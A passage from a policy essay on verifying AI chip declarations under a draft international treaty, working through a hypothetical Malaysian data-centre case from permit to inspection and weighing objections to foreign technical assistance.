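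Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within a day or two. This avoids a search of the building, and they expect it to add little work because data centers already replace about 0.45 percent of such chips each year. For a company with 4,000 chips, that is 18 replacements a year, so a request for 30 chips would be a noticeable burden. If an owner refused, the authority would still need a right of entry.

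Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as usable now, but labor-intensive. Inspectors can still be deceived during a visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to Supermicro, who allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Inspectors therefore need the legal power to turn servers on and test them, and enough expertise to do it.

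Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave legal obstacles out of their analysis, and accept that these may become a problem before the technical limits do. That seems likely in a hub, where outside evidence can raise suspicion but only the host can order a building opened.

### From a permit in Johor to a first declaration

Suppose Malaysia has joined the draft treaty, passed a law that follows the checklist and made its trade ministry, MITI, the national authority. A developer plans a 30-megawatt campus in Johor. A cloud company will rent it and install 20,000 H100s in 2,500 servers, which would draw up to 26 megawatts.

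| Step | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Johor's committee and the federal task force review the plans and send them to MITI | The plans describe the building but not the future tenant |
| Power connection | The power company agrees to supply the site and share meter data | Its contract or privacy rules prevent sharing |
| Chip order | The supplier sends MITI the serial numbers; the tenant gives 14 days' notice; the international body approves the transfer | A reseller hides the real buyer, or approval comes late |
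| Arrival | Customs officers compare the shipment with the supplier's list | Customs codes don't distinguish AI servers |
| Installation | The developer reports the tenant; the tenant counts its chips | Each assumes that the other will report |
| Declaration | The tenant files; MITI compares the filing with other records | MITI forwards the filing unchecked |
| Inspection | MITI officers and a lent engineer test a sample of servers | The tenant delays entry or shows dummies |
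| National register | MITI sends the checked entry to the international body | Investment officials ask MITI to overlook a problem |

The permit stage is the best time to set conditions. In Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026), Johor's chief minister says every application must pass a technical evaluation before it gets planning permission. MITI could ask the committee to require a floor plan, separate meters for each tenant and written consent to inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes design guidelines that make nuclear sites easier to inspect, and a short version for data centers would make later inspections easier too.

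There are few enough projects that one official could read every file. The federal task force approved 27 between February 2025 and mid-October 2026, or between one and two a month, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). It had received more than 40 applications in 2026 by mid-September, according to The Star's *Data centre task force receives over 40 applications in 2026* (2026). Existing campuses would miss this step, so for them MITI would have to start with the developer's list of tenants.

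Water permits would be a poor substitute for a chip count. Johor has approved 21 million liters of treated water a day for data centers, out of 73 million requested. At the rate of water use AMRO assumes, the approved amount would support only 500 megawatts, less than half of Johor's current capacity. Some sites may use recycled water or need less water than AMRO assumes.

Suppose the tenant declares 18,400 chips, 1,600 fewer than the supplier delivered. A satellite would not reveal the difference, and neither would the electricity meter if the site runs at a typical 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Computers with 20,000 chips would then draw 16 to 21 megawatts, and those with 18,400 would draw 14 to 19, so a reading of 17 would fit both. Only the delivery list would expose the gap. The gap matters because 1,600 H100s could finish a prohibited training run in about 18 days.

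The inspectors should choose their sample from the supplier's list. If 200 of the 2,500 servers on it are missing, a random sample of 36 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing server. A sample from the tenant's own inventory, which lists only the other 2,300, could not reveal that any were missing.

The tenant might explain that it sold 200 servers to a firm in Kuala Lumpur. MITI would then check whether the tenant gave notice of the transfer and whether the buyer declared the servers. If neither had done so, officials would need a warrant for the buyer's building. They would also need superiors who wanted them to ask for one, even if the investment agency hoped the tenant would rent a second hall.

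### Objections to assistance

An engineer on loan from an American or Chinese institute might serve the lender's interests, for example by steering inspections toward a rival's tenants. Staff from the international body might not look neutral either, because under the draft treaty the Executive Council's members, initially the United States and China, would fund that body. This would be awkward for Malaysia, which wants business from both countries.

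A hub could reduce the risk by choosing engineers from a list that includes several nationalities and having its own officials decide which sites to inspect. But the hub could then reject the most thorough engineers. Training carries a similar risk, since officials who learn what inspectors look for could help a state-owned company hide it. Lenders should therefore teach ordinary checking freely but withhold the details of their intelligence methods.

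Rich hubs such as Singapore and the Gulf states don't need financial aid. They could recruit some engineers directly and pay the full cost of any they borrowed, leaving grants for poorer states. But they can't easily buy delivery data that belongs to foreign companies and governments, or hire an inspector whose career doesn't depend on them. For these hubs, "assistance" would mostly mean access to records and people, and they might accept it more readily under another name.

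The hardest objection to answer is that assistance can't make a government want to find undeclared chips. A reluctant state could use the help to stall, holding workshops and revising drafts for years, as some members of the chemical weapons treaty appear to have done. So assistance should come with deadlines, such as six months for a bill and a year for a first register of large clusters. If a hub has had a checklist, delivery records and borrowed engineers for a year and still has no register, other governments can reasonably conclude that it doesn't want one.
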